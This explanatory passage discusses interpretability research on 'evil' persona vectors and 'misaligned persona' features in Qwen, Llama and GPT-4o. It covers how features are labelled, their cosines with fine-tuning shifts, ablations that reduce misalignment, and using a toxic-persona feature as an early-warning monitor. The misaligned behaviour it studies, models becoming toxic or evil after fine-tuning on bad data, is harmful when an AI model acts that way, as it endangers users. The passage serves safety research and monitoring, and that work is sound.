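"Evil" is broad enough to have facets. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts evil text from a language model into four types described by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose self-regard is threatened, harm done for the sake of ideals, and sadism. The second and third types were rare in the model's text, so its "evil" vector may represent a narrower trait than the word suggests.

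Splitting can lead to jangles when an automated labeller describes each piece separately. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) examined a dictionary of 131,072 features for Qwen2.5-7B. The language model Claude described one feature as detecting sarcasm with "exaggerated enthusiasm, mock agreement" and another as detecting "sarcastic, passive-aggressive, or dismissive" language. These may be two kinds of sarcasm or near-duplicates with different labels. The post reports each feature's cosine with the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted the model (.141 and .117), but not the features' cosine with each other. By the rule for two measures and a standard, the features' cosine with each other could be anywhere from about −.97 to about 1.

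The same post also gives one feature two different names. Claude's label for feature 127533 in Llama-3.1-8B mentions toxic and discriminatory speech, especially in prompts that ask a model to role-play. The human author looked at where the feature was active and called it an "about to output discriminatory content" feature, because it was often active on the opening quotation mark. Someone who read both descriptions without the feature's number could easily think they described two features.

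The dictionary for Llama has a separate "evil persona" feature, number 87027. Its cosine with the direction of the fine-tuning shift was .081, compared with .134 for the toxic-speech feature. Ten misalignment-related features had cosines between .079 and .134. If they were mutually perpendicular, together they would account for only 11 percent of the shift's squared length. Yet removing them significantly reduced misalignment in Llama, and removing the ten found in Qwen did the same in that model. A small part of a direction can have a large effect on behaviour, so these features could matter a great deal even if none of them is "the" misalignment direction.

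### The case for separate names

Researchers cannot determine whether GPT-4o's toxic persona feature is the same as an evil vector in Qwen just by measuring the angle between them. Each model has its own coordinates, so the cosine between directions from two models is meaningless unless researchers first find a way to match the coordinates. Outsiders also cannot compute evil or misalignment directions in GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released its internals. Until someone makes the comparison, readers can at least tell from the separate names that the directions came from different procedures.

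Separate names also help readers tell which direction a finding is about. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5 percent of the training data was bad, before their ordinary tests detected any misalignment. That makes the feature a promising early warning. If a company read about this result under the general name "persona vectors" and monitored an evil vector instead, it would be relying on something nobody had shown for that vector.

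Because the names differ, a company might install separate monitors for toxic personas, evil and misalignment, and feel reassured when none of them raises an alarm. If all three measure nearly the same direction, the second and third add little protection.
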